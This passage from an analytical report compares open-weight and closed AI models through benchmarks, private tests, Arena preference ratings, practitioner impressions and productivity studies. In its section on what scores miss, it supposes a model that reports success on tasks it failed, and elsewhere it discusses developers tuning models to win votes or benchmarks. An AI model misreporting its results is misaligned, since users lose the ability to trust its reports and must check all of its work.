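| DeepSeek V4 Pro (open-weight) | 74% | 44% |
| GPT-5.4 mini (closed) | 73% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (closed) | 79% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 (closed) | 87% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 (closed) | 81% | 78% |

The open-weight model GLM-5.2 trails GPT-5.5 by 6 points on the public test and by 36 on the private one. But GPT-5.4 mini, a small closed model from OpenAI, scores almost exactly the same as the two open-weight models on both tests. If the open-weight models' drop from the public test to the private one is a sign that their public scores are inflated, then the similar drop for GPT-5.4 mini is a sign that its public score is inflated too.

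The results for Opus 4.8 are also evidence against the idea that open models' public scores are inflated. Its odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) are 2.2 times those of GLM-5.2 on both the public and private tests. GPT-5.5's odds are 1.4 times those of GLM-5.2 on the public test and 5 times on the private one. How much the gap grows on the private test therefore depends on which closed model is compared. The most likely explanation is that porting a whole program is a different skill from fixing a fault, and that GPT-5.5 is unusually good at porting while the open-weight models of spring 2026 were not. Developers may well have trained hard for SWE-Bench Verified, but nothing in the table suggests that developers of open models did so more than developers of closed ones.

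The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) covers only computer security, so it doesn't extend this comparison to Kimi K3, the next open-weight leader.

### When an index goes mostly private

The clearest evidence of score inflation seems to come from October, when Artificial Analysis released version 5 of its Intelligence Index. The company had already given held-out tests more weight in September, saying it wanted to prevent gaming (Artificial Analysis, 2026). Version 5 moved 60% of the weight to tests with private questions or withheld answers. *The Biggest Benchmark in AI Just Updated* (Pearl, 2026) reports that Kimi K3.1 Pro, which Moonshot had launched the week before, fell from fourth place to ninth. Its distance from the top model grew from 3 points to 12.

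Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights, so strictly speaking it was still a closed model. Among models anyone could download that week, the gap went from 12 points to 26. *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线* (杨, 2026) reports that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GLM-5.3 tied for the best score in this group at 32, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5.

No model got worse that week, so the new tests account for the whole change. But Artificial Analysis changed much more than whether the questions were private. It added two tests, upgraded three and removed three. It also made the index harder, so points on the two versions aren't comparable.

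Results from one of the new private tests, Cognition's FrontierCode 2.0, suggest that secrecy was not the main reason for the larger gap. The test has 132 tasks from real open-source projects and grades each on whether the project's maintainers would accept the change. Failing a single essential check means a score of zero. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 28%, Kimi K3.1 Pro 25.5% and Google's closed Gemini 4 Argon 25.7%. Argon scored 50 on the whole index, 18 points above the DeepSeek model, but this test did not contribute to that lead.

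Science is a better candidate. It makes up a quarter of version 5, and the physicist Stephen Hsu, whom Pearl quotes, says that Chinese laboratories have not made mathematics and science a priority at all. Open-weight models were already weak at research-level physics in April. This suggests that the laboratories have neglected the subject, and a public physics test would show the resulting weakness equally well.

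An open-weight model did very well on another private test in the index, AA-Briefcase, the set of simulated business projects. According to Artificial Analysis's *Kimi K3* (2026), Kimi K3 scored 1543 in July, behind only Claude Fable 5 at 1574 and ahead of every OpenAI model. Fable 5 was the first closed model at that level, and Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights seven weeks after Fable 5's release. The lag on this fully private test of office work was therefore under two months, shorter than on any of the composite indices.

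Kimi K3 took nearly an hour per task and cost more to run than Claude Opus 4.8, but it plainly hadn't memorised the answers. Its predecessor, Kimi K2.6, had scored 816, far below Opus 4.8's 1347. A jump that large in about three months is roughly what one would expect if Moonshot had acquired good training environments for office work, though no published evidence shows that it did.

### Furniture and other unfamiliar work

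Epoch AI's furniture test helps to show how unfamiliar subject matter can affect the gap. The test has 60 photographs from three IKEA builds. DoNews' *GPT-6 Astra在宜家家具组装测试中达80%准确率* (2026), a machine-written news brief, says that the furniture is deliberately misassembled and that the model must find the error using the instructions. It names Kimi K3 as the open-weight model that trails by about seven months. Epoch AI reports that the best score rose from 28% to 80% in ten months, which is about 5 points a month. With only 60 photographs, chance alone moves a mid-range score by about 6 points in either direction, which is equivalent to more than a month of lag.

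The seven-month lag is three months longer than Epoch AI's headline figure for general capability, but only one month longer than its figure without the tie rule. The furniture test's sample is too small to show that the two lags differ. If the extra delay is real, the use of images is a plausible explanation. Epoch AI has the impression that AI models are generally worse at visual and spatial reasoning than at reasoning about text, which would leave trailing models with more catching up to do.

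WeirdML shows some of the longest delays. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, an analysis of its results from about August 2025, estimates that open developers took more than a year to match GPT-4. Neither DeepSeek R1 nor its improved May 2025 version caught up with the closed reasoning models on these tasks, and neither did that summer's Qwen3, Kimi K2 or GLM-4.5. After 11 months, no open-weight model had matched o1's advance on WeirdML, although the May version of R1 had already done so on SemiAnalysis's better-known reasoning tests.

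That history also affects the trend in the 17-benchmark study, which counts a gap only once an open-weight model has closed it. While R1 and its successors were failing to match o1 on WeirdML, the trend did not include that gap. It could be added only later, as a gap of more than 11 months. Part of the growth since January 2025 may therefore come from gaps that opened in 2024 but were counted later.

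Lambert names WeirdML and ARC-AGI-2 as tests where open-weight models are very far behind, and describes both as unlike anything developers train for. He adds that open-weight models are unexpectedly strong on countless other obscure tests. ARC-AGI-2 is also awkward for measuring a lag, because CAISI's 46% for V4 Pro isn't directly comparable with the official scores, which are about six points higher than CAISI's for the same closed models.

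### Biases that widen the gap on private tests

Private tests have problems of their own, and most of them make open-weight models look further behind than they are.

Testing an open-weight Chinese model through its developer's own service means sending the developer the secret questions. Ihle and colleagues avoid this by using other hosts that promise to keep no data, and they say METR and Epoch AI take the same care. These hosts sometimes serve a slightly broken version of the model because of a bug or a poor implementation, and small faults are hard to notice. Closed models don't have this problem because they run on their makers' own servers.

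CAISI avoids hosting faults by downloading the weights and running them itself. It first checks that it can reproduce the developer's published scores on a public multiple-choice exam, though this check would miss a fault that appears only after hours of work. Its lags of six and eight months are at or below the bottom of the 8-to-10-month range from private tests, as would be expected if hosting faults had lengthened the private figure, but the test suites differ too much to say by how much.

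The prompt also affects scores. CAISI used a special prompt from Z.ai for its mathematics tests of GLM-5.2, and scores were 5 to 10% lower without it. An evaluator using one standard prompt for every model would have recorded the lower scores.

Four of the eight "private" benchmarks in the 17-benchmark study are also less private for closed developers than for open ones. OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and has access to most of its problems, which affects both FrontierMath tests in the set. The organisers of the two ARC-AGI tests keep the questions off the web, but testing a closed model sends them through its developer's servers. Contamination may therefore have raised closed models' scores on these private tests too, making them cross the thresholds too early and the gap look too long.

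Luck also slightly lengthens the measured lag, because evaluators usually test more closed models than open-weight ones, and the first model to pass a threshold tends to be one that scored above its true ability. Suppose five equally able closed models and two equally able open-weight ones take a test on which chance moves scores by about 3 points. On average, the best closed score will be 3.5 points too high and the best open-weight score 1.7 points too high. If the best closed models improve by 3 points a month, that 1.8-point difference adds about 18 days to the lag. Public tests have the same bias, so luck makes the private gap larger than the public one only where private evaluators test even fewer open-weight models.

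### How much of the difference is inflation

Contamination and narrow targeting together probably account for less than half of the four-month difference, perhaps one to two months. This estimate is a judgement, since nobody has run the matched experiment needed to test it. It would be higher without GPT-5.4 mini's scores on the two programming tests and Kimi K3's on AA-Briefcase, because a large hidden inflation in open-weight scores should have shown up in both. The estimate is above zero because open developers have an obvious motive to tune for benchmarks, Lambert sees them doing so to a mild degree, and the Intelligence Index moved sharply against them when Artificial Analysis withheld more of the answers. Strict contamination is probably the smaller part, since all developers train on the same web.

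The remaining two or three months would then come from subject matter, self-reported public scores, and the way evaluators host, select and schedule open-weight models. Only the last is a fault of the private tests. A model that has not been trained on a kind of work is behind on it, whether its developer neglected the subject or is waiting for the price of training environments to fall. For someone who wants to use an open-weight model on unfamiliar work, the longer figure is therefore closer to the truth, although CAISI's figure of six to eight months seems safer than eight to ten.

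Ihle and colleagues suspect that the gap is even larger on real work. Private benchmarks also tend to use tasks that a program can check, developers train on such tasks because they are easy to grade, and closed laboratories have more business customers to learn from. They call this speculation, and none of their 17 benchmarks can test it.

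## What preference votes measure

Benchmarks mostly use tasks whose answers someone can check. In a preference arena, users ask whatever they like and vote on the answers, without an answer key. The best-known site, Arena, began at the University of California, Berkeley, as Chatbot Arena and was later called LMArena. By 22 November 2026, its text board alone had collected 9.2 million votes on 427 models (Arena, 2026). A model's lag behind closed models can differ greatly between Arena's boards. GLM-5.2 was about a week behind at building web pages and about seven months behind at conversation.

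### From a vote to a rating

On the text leaderboard, according to Willison, the site picks two models at random, hides their names and asks the user to choose between their answers. *WebDev Arena*, by Vichare, Angelopoulos and colleagues, describes a version for programming, where both models build a web application from the same request.

Arena turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each AI model a single rating R:

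P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_A − R_B)/400))

Two models with equal ratings should each win half the votes. A model should win 54% of the votes with a 30-point lead, 64% with a 100-point lead and 91% with a 400-point lead.

As with the ECI, a program fits all the ratings together, so even models that were never matched against each other can be compared, and only differences between ratings are meaningful. CodeSOTA's *Best Open-Weight Models* (2026) reports that the best open-weight model on the text board in March was 3.1% behind the leader. Percentages are meaningless on this scale, but the figure implies a difference of about 46 points. With that lead, the top model should win 57% of votes.

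Small differences take far more votes to establish than large ones. Roughly 500 votes between two models are enough to show that a 30-point lead is more than luck, but a one-point lead requires nearly half a million.

### Where open-weight models stand

In mid-November 2026, the top closed model on Arena's text board was Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, rated 1526. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3, ranked 20th at 1487. A 39-point gap means people should prefer Kimi's answer to Gemini's about 44% of the time. Kimi K3 was two points ahead of the best OpenAI model, effectively a tie.

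The gap has not shrunk steadily. According to Tunguz (2026), an investor, closed models were far ahead in 2023, competed closely with open ones for nearly a year after DeepSeek R1, and pulled ahead again in 2026. Arena's current ratings are broadly consistent with this. R1 has 1398 points, four fewer than OpenAI's o1, which came out five weeks earlier. Tunguz credits the new closed lead partly to GPT-5.2, but that can't be right for text, where GPT-5.2 ranks 108th and the open-weight GLM-5 ranks 73rd. Models from Google, Meta and Anthropic hold all the places above Kimi K3.

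Open-weight models have done better on the web development leaderboard. In December 2024, Willison found one openly licensed model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, in the top six. The 2026 ratings come from LMArena's *WebDev Leaderboard* (2026) for January, Arena for February and June, and Notebookcheck's *Kimi K3 tops AI benchmark in a first for Chinese models* for July.

| Date in 2026 | Best closed model | Best open-weight model | Closed lead | Votes the closed model should win |
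|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 January | Claude Opus 4.5, 1511 | GLM-4.7, 1444 | 67 | 60% |
| 12 February | Claude Opus 4.6, 1567 | GLM-5, 1449 | 118 | 66% |
| 19 June | Claude Fable 5, 1654 | GLM-5.2, 1593 | 61 | 59% |
| 16 July | Claude Fable 5, 1631 | Kimi K3, 1679 (weights not yet out) | −48 | 43% |

In July, Kimi K3 became the first Chinese model to top that board, where its predecessor had been 18th. Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that developers in blind tests preferred it to every leading American model for coding the front end, the part of a website that users see. Anastasios Angelopoulos, Arena's chief executive, told Fortune (2026) that open-source Chinese models were now surpassing closed American ones. That claim was too strong, because Kimi K3 led on one kind of work, Moonshot had not yet released its weights, and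 the model was in the top ten for text but not first.

Fable 5's rating fell 23 points between June and July without any announced change to the model. The likely reason is that on 12 July Arena discarded all of the model's web development votes from before 1 July (Arena, *Leaderboard Changelog*, 2026). Kimi K3 would still have led by 25 points at Fable 5's older rating. Hashnode's *Kimi K3 took first place on frontend coding* (2026) dates the release of Kimi K3's weights to 27 July, the same day Arena added Anthropic's next model, Claude Opus 5, to the board.

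Agent Arena, which opened in June, ranks models using signals from people's real working sessions rather than paired votes. According to 问舟 (2026), in *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, these signals include whether people confirm that a task is finished, complain or have to correct the model, and whether the model's commands fail. Randomised comparisons are then used to estimate how much each model improves results over the average model. In early November, after more than 17,500 sessions, Kimi K3.1 Pro led the open-weight models at +5.1% and ranked 13th overall. Kimi K3 had scored +0.9%.

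The closed lead is much larger here. At the launch in June, GPT-5.5 scored +10.7% and the best open-weight model, GLM-5.1, scored +3.4%, a gap of 7.3 percentage points. In the autumn, Arena's *Net Improvement x Cost/task from real Agent Mode tasks* showed Claude Opus 5.5 at +20.35%, about 15 points above Kimi K3.1 Pro. The gap had roughly doubled, but Arena had also changed the scoring. Its old measure of how well a model takes correction gave no credit for needing less correction, which Arena said was an advantage of the newest frontier models. The new measure gives that credit, which probably explains some of the increase.

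### What a voter can see

Anyone comparing two answers can see at once which is longer, better laid out and friendlier. Checking a proof or a legal argument takes time and knowledge, and voters don't have to do it. Factors unrelated to the answers also affect votes. When Arena began turning some ordinary chats into comparisons, it found that users favoured the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if a model from the same company had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena now corrects for both effects.

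The text ratings reflect little of a model's ability, as two Anthropic models show. Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, has 1503 points on the text board, and Claude Fable 5.2, from nine months later, has 1502. On Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which uses the session signals, Fable 5.2 is first by 107 points, Opus 4.6 is not in the top 15, and Kimi K3.1 Pro is 24th of 69.

The mix of prompts explains some of this. Arena classes only 5.5% of prompts as expert-level. If a closed model won every vote on those prompts and half the votes on the rest, it would win 52.75% of all votes, a lead of just 19 points. A 39-point gap on the text leaderboard is therefore consistent with a very large difference on hard questions, or with a slight preference for the closed model's manner on all questions.

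Web development votes are better evidence, because the user can click through the result. Epoch AI's *Text Arena (Coding)* notes that the site shows voters applications even when they contain errors, so a page that doesn't work can lose votes. But a voter who sees only the finished page can't easily tell whether the code is secure or whether another programmer could maintain it. Votes also depend on taste. Gizmochina (2026) reported that GLM-5.2 came first in a web design category of Design Arena, another voting site, on 20 June, ahead of Claude Fable 5. On Arena's board a day earlier, it was 61 points behind Fable 5. The Design Arena category was for pages written in a single round, while Arena's board includes longer work with tools. Gizmochina singles out GLM-5.2's clean layouts for praise.

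Arena tries to remove the effect of style from its ratings statistically. *Does Style Matter?* (Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, 2024) added terms to the Bradley–Terry formula for differences in length and in formatting, such as headings, lists and bold type. The resulting ratings estimate how people would vote if both answers had the same length and formatting. Length had by far the largest effect. The adjustment raised the open-weight Llama 3.1 405B to third place on hard prompts and lowered GPT-4o mini, a small closed model. Style had therefore made open-weight models look worse in that comparison, though its effect varies by model. The adjustment doesn't correct for qualities it doesn't measure, such as charm and flattery.

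### Llama 4 and the Leaderboard Illusion

Meta provided the most extreme case of a model tuned to win votes. In April 2025 it released the open-weight Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an arena rating of 1417, which was enough for second place. The rating came from an experimental version that was optimised for conversation and that nobody could download. When Arena tested the version Meta had released, it came 32nd. Arena said Meta should have made the difference clearer. It also published a sample of the votes and tightened its own rules.

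Comparing both versions with Llama 3.1 405B gives a rough estimate of how much the tuning raised Maverick's score. The experimental Maverick was 149 points above that model in April 2025. The released Maverick is now nine points below it, at 1327 against 1336. The difference between the two versions is 158 points, enough to win 71% of votes. Part of this comes from style adjustment, which the text board now applies by default, but in April 2025 the adjustment moved the experimental version only from second place to fifth. The arena would have shown almost no lag between open and closed models that week. Willison quotes Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, as saying afterwards, "We're going to index primarily on the products."

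*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that private testing went well beyond this episode. A few developers could enter several unreleased variants of a model and publish only the highest-rated. Meta tested 27 before releasing Llama 4. Selecting variants this way inflates ratings even if they are all equally good. With a margin of error of 10 points either way, the luckiest of 27 identical variants would be rated about 10 points too high.

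The paper also found that developers got very unequal amounts of data from the arena. Google received an estimated 19.2% and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models together received 29.7%. The data show what voters ask and like, and in the paper's experiments, training on them raised a model's win rate on arena-style prompts by up to 112% in relative terms. On balance, the arrangement probably made open-weight models look further behind than they were, although the developer with the 27 variants was then the leading American publisher of open weights.

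Arena disputed the findings, saying that the paper contained factual errors and that a developer who chooses to submit fewer models for testing isn't being treated unfairly. But its later changes address some of the complaints. In July 2025 it began giving less weight to pairings that appear very often. In September it began marking the rating of a model tested anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes had come in, which should lower a score that was high by chance. It also began discarding votes from users with statistically odd voting patterns. None of these changes stops a developer from trying out many variants or using the data to learn what voters like.

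### Lags in months

The lag formula can be applied to Arena's ratings as well as to index scores. In November, Kimi K3 had 1487 points on the text board. The first closed model to match that rating was Claude Opus 4.6, which joined the board on 6 February. Moonshot published Kimi K3's weights 171 days later, so the lag was 5.6 months.

But Gemini 3 Pro, on the board since 18 November 2025, has 1486 points. If it had one more, the lag would be 251 days, or 8.2 months. The published margin of error is four points either way for both models. Settling a one-point difference would take half a million direct comparisons, and Kimi K3 has only about 41,000 votes in total. Refitting alone can also move a rating this much. When Gemini 3 Pro was new, LMArena's *Text Arena* (2025) listed Google's leading model at 1491. The votes therefore support a lag of 5.6 or 8.2 months for Kimi K3 about equally well.

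The lag isn't always so sensitive to small changes in score. GLM-5.2 has 1475 points on the text board, and Epoch AI dates its weights to 16 June 2026. Gemini 3 Pro was again the first closed model at that level, which gives a lag of 6.9 months. Adding or subtracting four points doesn't change this lag, because Gemini 3 Pro scored about 20 points higher than the best earlier closed model. The lag on the ECI is also 6.9 months, although the exact match is probably a coincidence.

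On Arena's web development board, the lag for GLM-5.2 almost disappears. The best closed model had a score of 1567 on 5 June, and GLM-5.2 scored 1593 two weeks later. The first closed model to score higher, Claude Fable 5, had joined the board on 10 June, six days before Z.ai published GLM-5.2's weights. No lag can be calculated for Kimi K3 at its July rating of 1679, because no closed model had yet scored that high.

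Preference votes can also understate a model's progress, as Kimi K3.1 Pro shows. Its text rating is 1485, slightly below Kimi K3's, and Gemini 3 Pro had reached that level 351 days before K3.1 Pro's weights came out. That delay is hard to reconcile with Raschka's figure of 64 days on the Progress Index. The main reason must be that Moonshot improved the model at long tasks with tools, as its Agent Arena results suggest, and people who vote on chat answers hardly noticed.

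### Votes as evidence

Arena's voting procedure resembles a benchmark. Arena chooses the models at random and hides their names, so a user's opinion of Chinese or American companies is unlikely to affect the result, and it collects enough votes to calculate a margin of error. Developers can also train models to win votes, just as they can train them to score well on a benchmark.

Each vote records an impression, which nobody checks against a correct answer. Votes are therefore closer to practitioners' impressions than to benchmarks. On hard work they are weaker evidence than practitioners' impressions, because an engineer who relies on a model's code eventually finds out whether it works, while a text voter may have left after a minute. Some sites narrow this difference by collecting choices during actual work. According to Carnegie Mellon University, Copilot Arena ranks models by how often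 programmers choose their suggestions. Experts who compare finished professional work also judge in pairs, but they know what a good result looks like.

The text ratings are decent evidence that an open-weight model is now good enough for everyday conversation, since they imply that people would prefer Kimi K3 to the best closed model in 44 of 100 comparisons. The web development ratings support the stronger claim that, for pages a user can inspect, open-weight models trailed closed ones by days or not at all in the summer of 2026. Neither set of ratings is much use for estimating the lag on work that takes hours to do or check.

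## What practitioners report and what usage data show

In 2026, experienced users who named a figure put open-weight models roughly three to nine months behind closed ones, close to the gap on the indices. Some of them also found open-weight models less dependable than closed models with the same scores. Open-weight models still received most of the traffic on some platforms where users can pick any model. People often choose a model for its price, so heavy use doesn't refute the complaints.

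### What heavy users say

In *Open models in perpetual catch-up*, published in February, Lambert (2026) estimated that open models trailed closed ones by about six months, expected the gap to settle at six to nine months, and admitted to still paying for closed models. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed models tend to be more robust and more useful than open ones with similar scores. In practice, Lambert wrote in April, open-weight models cope worse with a long context (everything the model has to take into account, including the conversation so far), and users have to clear it and start again more often than with Claude or with Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. Lambert also called open-weight models strong and far closer to closed ones than many people had expected.

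Lambert helped build the open Olmo models and is a prominent advocate of open weights, so these complaints deserve more weight than the same complaints from an employee of a closed laboratory.

In July, after Moonshot announced Kimi K3, Lambert wrote in Interconnects that the gap had shrunk from "the debated 6-9 months" to perhaps three to five. This estimate is weaker evidence than it looks because he published it within days of the announcement, before anyone could download the weights, and cited mostly Moonshot's launch material and Kimi K3's leaderboard rankings. It is largely an expert's reading of the scores, so treating it as separate support for the indices would count the same evidence twice.

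In *Open models recap*, a podcast recorded with Lambert the week after the announcement, Florian Brand described using Kimi K3, through Moonshot's $200 plan, on software for Prime Intellect, an AI company. He found its code simpler and much easier to read than Codex's, but a second pass with Codex turned up unusual cases that Kimi K3 had missed. For this kind of work, he put Kimi K3 at the level of GPT-5.4 or GPT-5.5. GPT-5.4 came out in March and GPT-5.5 came out 95 days before Kimi K3's weights, so his impression implies a lag of about three to five months. The lag for the same model is 4.7 months on the ECI and 3.1 months on the Progress Index.

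SemiAnalysis wrote in August that nobody had used DeepSeek R1 for economically valuable work, while GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks that Anthropic made its money from. The claim about R1 is surely an exaggeration, but it shows that a good benchmark score in early 2025 was weak evidence of usefulness. SemiAnalysis's staff still preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work, even though Kimi K3 could beat it on their own composite of benchmarks.

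That preference doesn't show how far Kimi K3 trails, because Claude Fable 5 was only seven weeks older than Kimi K3's weights. Its users would prefer it whether Kimi K3 was two months or a year behind. To estimate the lag from an impression, a user has to name the specific older closed model that feels about equal, as Brand did. Brand also called GLM-5.2 roughly "Sonnet-ish", but Anthropic has released many versions of Claude Sonnet, and the lag depends on which one Brand meant.

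Some practitioners are more positive. Brand thought Kimi K3 could serve as the main agent for much of the work, with GLM-5.2 handling simpler jobs under it. In August, Willison (2026) called Qwen 3.8 27B "a truly astonishing model". With 27 billion parameters, it scored one point below the 753-billion-parameter GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. Willison was praising this score, however, and the post doesn't describe any work done with the model.

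These three sources are less independent than they seem. Brand writes with Lambert at Interconnects and helped SemiAnalysis choose the models and benchmarks for its comparison, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had worked separately.

### What users notice and scores miss

Most benchmarks record whether a model finished the task, but users also care about how it fails. Suppose two models each solve 80 out of 100 tasks. On its 20 failures, one model stops and explains where it got stuck, while the other reports success. They get the same score, but the second model's user has to check all 100 results.

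Long sessions are another example. When an agent loses track of what it was doing, its user has to summarise the work so far, open a new session and explain the task again. Benchmarks that start a new session for every question don't capture this extra work. Mozilla reports a result that supports Lambert's complaint about long contexts. On a test of finding several planted facts in a million tokens of text, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek V4 Pro 41%. This compares only two models, and few sessions run to a million tokens, but the difference is very large.

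Benchmarks also tend to have precise instructions, so that the answers can be graded. Real requests are often vague, and the model has to infer what the user wants. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, a blogger describes a July test that asked Kimi K3 to rebuild an existing web page from a detailed prompt and the original images. The blogger warned that the result might be much worse with a vaguer prompt.

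Kimi K3 did well when Brand asked several models to find something new in a year of data about open models. Most repeated analyses that Interconnects had already published. Kimi K3, which Brand had told to collect posts from Reddit, found forums that Brand hadn't considered and found that people there discuss good models a month or two before downloads take off. This was one of the things that impressed Brand most, but a benchmark would probably have missed it because it would be hard to write an answer key for such a vague request.

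Experienced people also judge work that has passed its tests. In March, METR (2026) asked four maintainers of well-known open-source projects to review 296 AI-written code changes for SWE-bench Verified, a public programming test. The maintainers would have rejected many changes that passed the automatic grader. Such reviews are still impressions, but they apply the same standard and tasks to every model, which makes them much better evidence than a general feeling that a model writes good code.

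Such reviews might not always favour closed models. A maintainer might rate Kimi K3's readable code higher than an automatic grader would, but would dislike the cases it missed, if anyone noticed them.

### How impressions mislead

People usually use a model through a product that includes a harness, and they credit or blame the model for both. SemiAnalysis found that GPT-5.2 scored higher on its benchmarks than Claude Opus 4.5, another closed model, but gave users a worse experience, which it attributes to Anthropic's better harness. It also explains its staff's preference for Claude Fable 5 partly by Anthropic's products. A company that used Kimi K3 in an equally good product might notice a smaller difference between Kimi K3 and Fable 5.

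Habit has a similar effect. Someone who has used Claude for a year knows how to phrase requests for it and when to distrust it, and has to learn this again for a new model. An afternoon's trial therefore favours the familiar model, which for most Western programmers is a closed one.

Lambert noticed the same mismatch between scores and usefulness in another closed model, Gemini 3. It had excellent benchmark results, but hardly anyone used it for agents. So closed models can also disappoint users after scoring well, and this doesn't necessarily mean the developer trained for the test.

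A model's settings can also change users' opinions of it. Willison asks each new model to draw a pelican riding a bicycle. DeepSeek V4 Flash drew a mangled bicycle with the pelican hovering above it at its default level of reasoning, but a sound bicycle with the pelican sitting on it at the high setting. A user who tried only the default once would have underrated the model. Hosting faults can lower users' opinions of an open-weight model as well as its test scores. Lambert said in February that some complaints about Qwen 3.5 might be due to faults in Alibaba's own service.

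Opinions also go out of date. Lambert lists GLM-5 in February 2026, GLM-5.2 in June, Kimi K3 in July and GLM-5.3 in August among the key open-weight releases. Anyone who gave up on GLM-5 in March and still had a low opinion of open models in September was judging them by a model three major releases old. Opinions of closed models go out of date too, but people who use a closed product every day usually get the new version automatically.

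Users' impressions of the gap can depend on which tasks they choose. Kimi K3 was especially good at building web pages, so a web designer might reasonably have thought that the gap was gone, while a programmer looking for rare faults in a large system could have concluded in the same week that it remained.

Users nearly always know which model they are using and roughly what it costs, so they are pleasantly surprised when a cheap model does fairly well and annoyed when an expensive one makes a mistake. Many people who comment on open models also have something at stake. The July essay *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* (2026) complains that self-interest on all sides has kept the discussion shallow. Lambert thinks many prominent commentators have an incentive to play down the best open models. Mozilla campaigns for open technology, and companies that host or resell open-weight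 models profit when people believe the models are good.

### How far people can trust a feeling of speed

In a randomised trial, METR tested the common impression that AI speeds up one's work (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*). The researchers recruited 16 programmers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each programmer listed real tasks and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether they could use AI on that task. The programmers recorded their time, and most also recorded their screens. When AI was allowed, they mainly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

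Across 246 tasks, the programmers expected AI to reduce their working time by 24% and afterwards believed it had done so by 20%. AI actually increased their time by 19%. Experts in economics and machine learning, who had only a description of the study, predicted reductions of 39% and 38%, respectively.

Both the tools and the result are now old. METR began a larger study in August 2025, with 57 programmers and more than 800 tasks, and published the results in February (METR, 2026). The results suggest that AI saved some time, but METR considers them unreliable because the people who benefit most from AI had started to avoid the experiment. Between 30% and 50% of the programmers said they held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made recruitment harder.

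| Period | Who | Change in time when AI is allowed |
|---|---|---|
| February–June 2025 | 16 programmers, their own estimate afterwards | −20% |
| February–June 2025 | The same 16, measured | +19% (interval +2% to +39%) |
| From August 2025 | 10 of the 16, measured | −18% (interval −38% to +9%) |
| From August 2025 | 47 new programmers, measured | −4% (interval −15% to +9%) |
| February–April 2026 | 349 technical workers, their own estimate | −67% (median answer of three times as fast) |

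The missing tasks can't easily explain the whole difference between the measurements and the estimates in the last row. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) assumed deliberately high speedups for the missing tasks and programmers and still found an overall speedup of only about 20%. But AI models improved between the experiment and the survey, and the two groups did different work, so some of the remaining difference may be real.

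The survey in the last row also comes from METR. When METR (2026) asked people how much more valuable their work had become, rather than how much faster, the median answers fell to between 1.4 and 2 times. One reason may be that people use AI for extra things that weren't worth doing before, such as building an elaborate dashboard for their data. METR examined seven people who claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more of its measures of value. It could check the public output of two of them, and concluded that both had overstated their gains. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group. METR weakly favours the explanation that its staff knew about the earlier trial and had learned to distrust their own sense of how much AI helps.

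In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, one participant in the original trial disputes some interpretations of it but likewise admits to being less confident now about feeling sped up.

These studies compare work with AI to work without it, so they aren't direct evidence about open-weight models. When a user compares two models, part of the error in judging time saved should cancel. If watching a model write code makes an hour feel shorter, it does so whether the model is open or closed. Error caused by a difference in response speed would not cancel. Brand uses GLM-5.2 largely because Prime Intellect has a very fast copy of it, and finds Kimi K3 much slower than GPT because Moonshot's servers are overloaded. A fast model that needs two corrections can feel more productive than a slow one that needs none, and the user may be wrong about which one saved time.

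The trial at least shows that experienced people can be wrong about the direction of a large effect on their own work. A three-month gap between two models probably has a smaller effect than having AI or not having it. Claims such as "it feels about three months behind" therefore need evidence beyond the feeling.

### Comparisons inside one product

Comparing models in the same harness removes one of the larger biases. In *I Tried Kimi K3 Inside Claude Code*, the blogger ran Kimi K3 in Anthropic's coding product and found that it handled files, edits and tools well enough that it was easy to forget the model had changed. Claude Code was built for Claude, so this was a fairly demanding test of Kimi K3. But the blogger ran it only once, did no comparison run, and could only assume that Claude Fable 5 had made the original page.

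*The State of Open-Weight Models in AI Code Review Workflows*, by Kondrashov, who works in marketing at Kilo, uses far more data. Kilo sells a tool that checks new code for faults, and customers can choose any of several hundred models to do the checking. Kilo classified 10,643 reviews between 22 June and 23 July 2026. The open-weight Kimi K2.7 Code flagged the most critical problems per review (0.179), followed by the closed Grok 4.5 (0.176) and the open-weight Laguna M.1 (0.171).

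Kondrashov's figures can't support the report's conclusion that open-weight models reached the top tier, because they count what each model flagged and nobody checked whether the problems were real. Claude Opus 4.8 flagged only 0.019 critical problems per review, about a ninth of Kimi's rate. A difference in how the models use the label "critical" is a much more likely explanation than one of Anthropic's best models being nearly useless. GPT-5.6 Sol labelled 92% of its findings as only warnings, yet it reported 0.285 security problems per review, far more than any other model.

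Customers also chose which model reviewed which code. Kilo offered GLM-5.2 under two labels, one of which could move to newer versions. Reviews under one label had, on average, twice as many critical findings as reviews under the other. Because the two labels referred to nearly the same model, the code under review or the way Kilo served the model must strongly affect the number of findings. Kondrashov notes that the useful figure would be how many findings programmers accept and fix.

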